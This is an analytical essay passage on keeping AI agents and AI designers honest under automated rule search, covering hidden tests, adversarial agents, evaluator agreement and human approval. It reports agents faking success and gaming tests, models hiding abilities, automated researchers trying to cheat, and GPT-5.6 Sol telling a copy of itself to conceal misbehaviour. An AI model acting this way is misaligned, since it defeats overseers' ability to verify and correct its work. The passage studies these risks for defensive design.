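Keeping tests secret and replacing them often makes it harder for a search to exploit their quirks. In the bonus example, a new set of tests that cut the chance of a successful fake from 0.9 to 0.5 would lead the search back to an honest contract, with a true payoff of 4.0. This works only if the new tests have different weaknesses from the old ones and the agent can't recognise or uncover them. In Chen and colleagues' study of alignment failures, all ten winning methods improved results on hidden benchmarks, which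 is encouraging. However, the small models in that study could do little to look for the tests, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol found some of METR's. If models can recognise artificial tests, tests based on records of real work may be more reliable.

A designer could also add agents to the inner loop to try to exploit each candidate rule, so that exploits appear during the search instead of after deployment. The designer still has to recognise successful exploits. If a hostile agent fakes success and the score counts it as genuine, the search will favour the rule that agent exploited. These agents' work therefore needs a more thorough check, such as having an expert examine the real outcome.

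Hostile agents also have to be as capable as the agents that will eventually work under the rule, and willing to use their full ability. The games in Engels and colleagues' study suggest that prompting may not ensure this. Stronger models were no better at playing the opponent in Debate or Wargames, and the researchers had to leave one model out of Wargames because it refused to play. They would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but many of the models were proprietary. If hostile agents find no exploit, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. A model might also hide its abilities, as in Bergemann's theory.

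### Stronger evaluators and human approval

Better AI evaluators should catch more fakes. In most of Engels and colleagues' games, overseers became more effective as their general ability increased. But it is hard to find an evaluator that is both stronger than the agents and trustworthy, and a company training its most capable model may have nothing stronger to evaluate it with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them.

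Current AI graders also disagree with people fairly often. DualEvolve uses a language model to grade how well its agents design and interpret experiments. Gao and colleagues compared these grades with 3,387 human judgements and found 83.1 per cent agreement. But most grades were positive, so chance alone would produce about 70 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.432, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the quality of the agents' decisions, kappa was only 0.271.

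Human approval seems well suited to a search, which may try thousands of candidates but selects only a few. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues for this division of labour in software, where agents propose many changes and accountable people concentrate on making the few final decisions.

For this to work, the person must be able to recognise a bad rule. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough. For example, someone who knew that real effort succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time would be suspicious of a bonus under which 90 per cent of the work passes. Other faults are harder to see, and the researchers who evolved auction rules misread one of their own short programs. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes research finding that human oversight is hardest to scale when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

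People may also approve rules without checking them properly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's ability to oversee from the oversight it carries out, because cost or negligence can lead it to do less than it could. An approver therefore needs the time and authority to reject a rule, and evidence other than the score. Reading the agents' work on a random sample of jobs would reveal faked success much sooner than reading the bonus scheme.

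### When the designer is an AI

When a language model proposes the candidate designs, the principal delegates twice, first to that model as designer and then to the agents. Like the agents, the designer may work towards a high score, so it can gain by deceiving the evaluator. It has more ways to do this than the agents do, because it can write rules that encourage them to produce misleading results. If the designer and the agents are copies of one model, they may share aims or mistakes.

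The DualEvolve test gives some evidence about designers, because the agents that rewrote the programs could have looked for the shortcuts themselves. None of the 112 programs used a shortcut unless the agents had a full list of them and permission to use them. But those programs came from only four searches, and programs within a search build on each other. If half of all such searches led to cheating, four in a row would still be clean about 6 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues, however, caught some of their automated researchers trying to cheat. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

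A principal can reduce this risk by judging how a designer works as well as what it achieves. DualEvolve does this by grading whether each experiment had a fair comparison, a testable hypothesis and a conclusion supported by the evidence. In two tests, revising the agents' instructions based on these grades led to better recommendations than revising them based on the gain in task score, although the margin was narrow in one of the tests. The grades don't decide which program wins, so an agent that impressed the grader with bad work would still have to pass the fixed acceptance rule. However, the grader and the agents were the same model, GLM-5.2, so they may make the same mistakes about what counts as a sound experiment.
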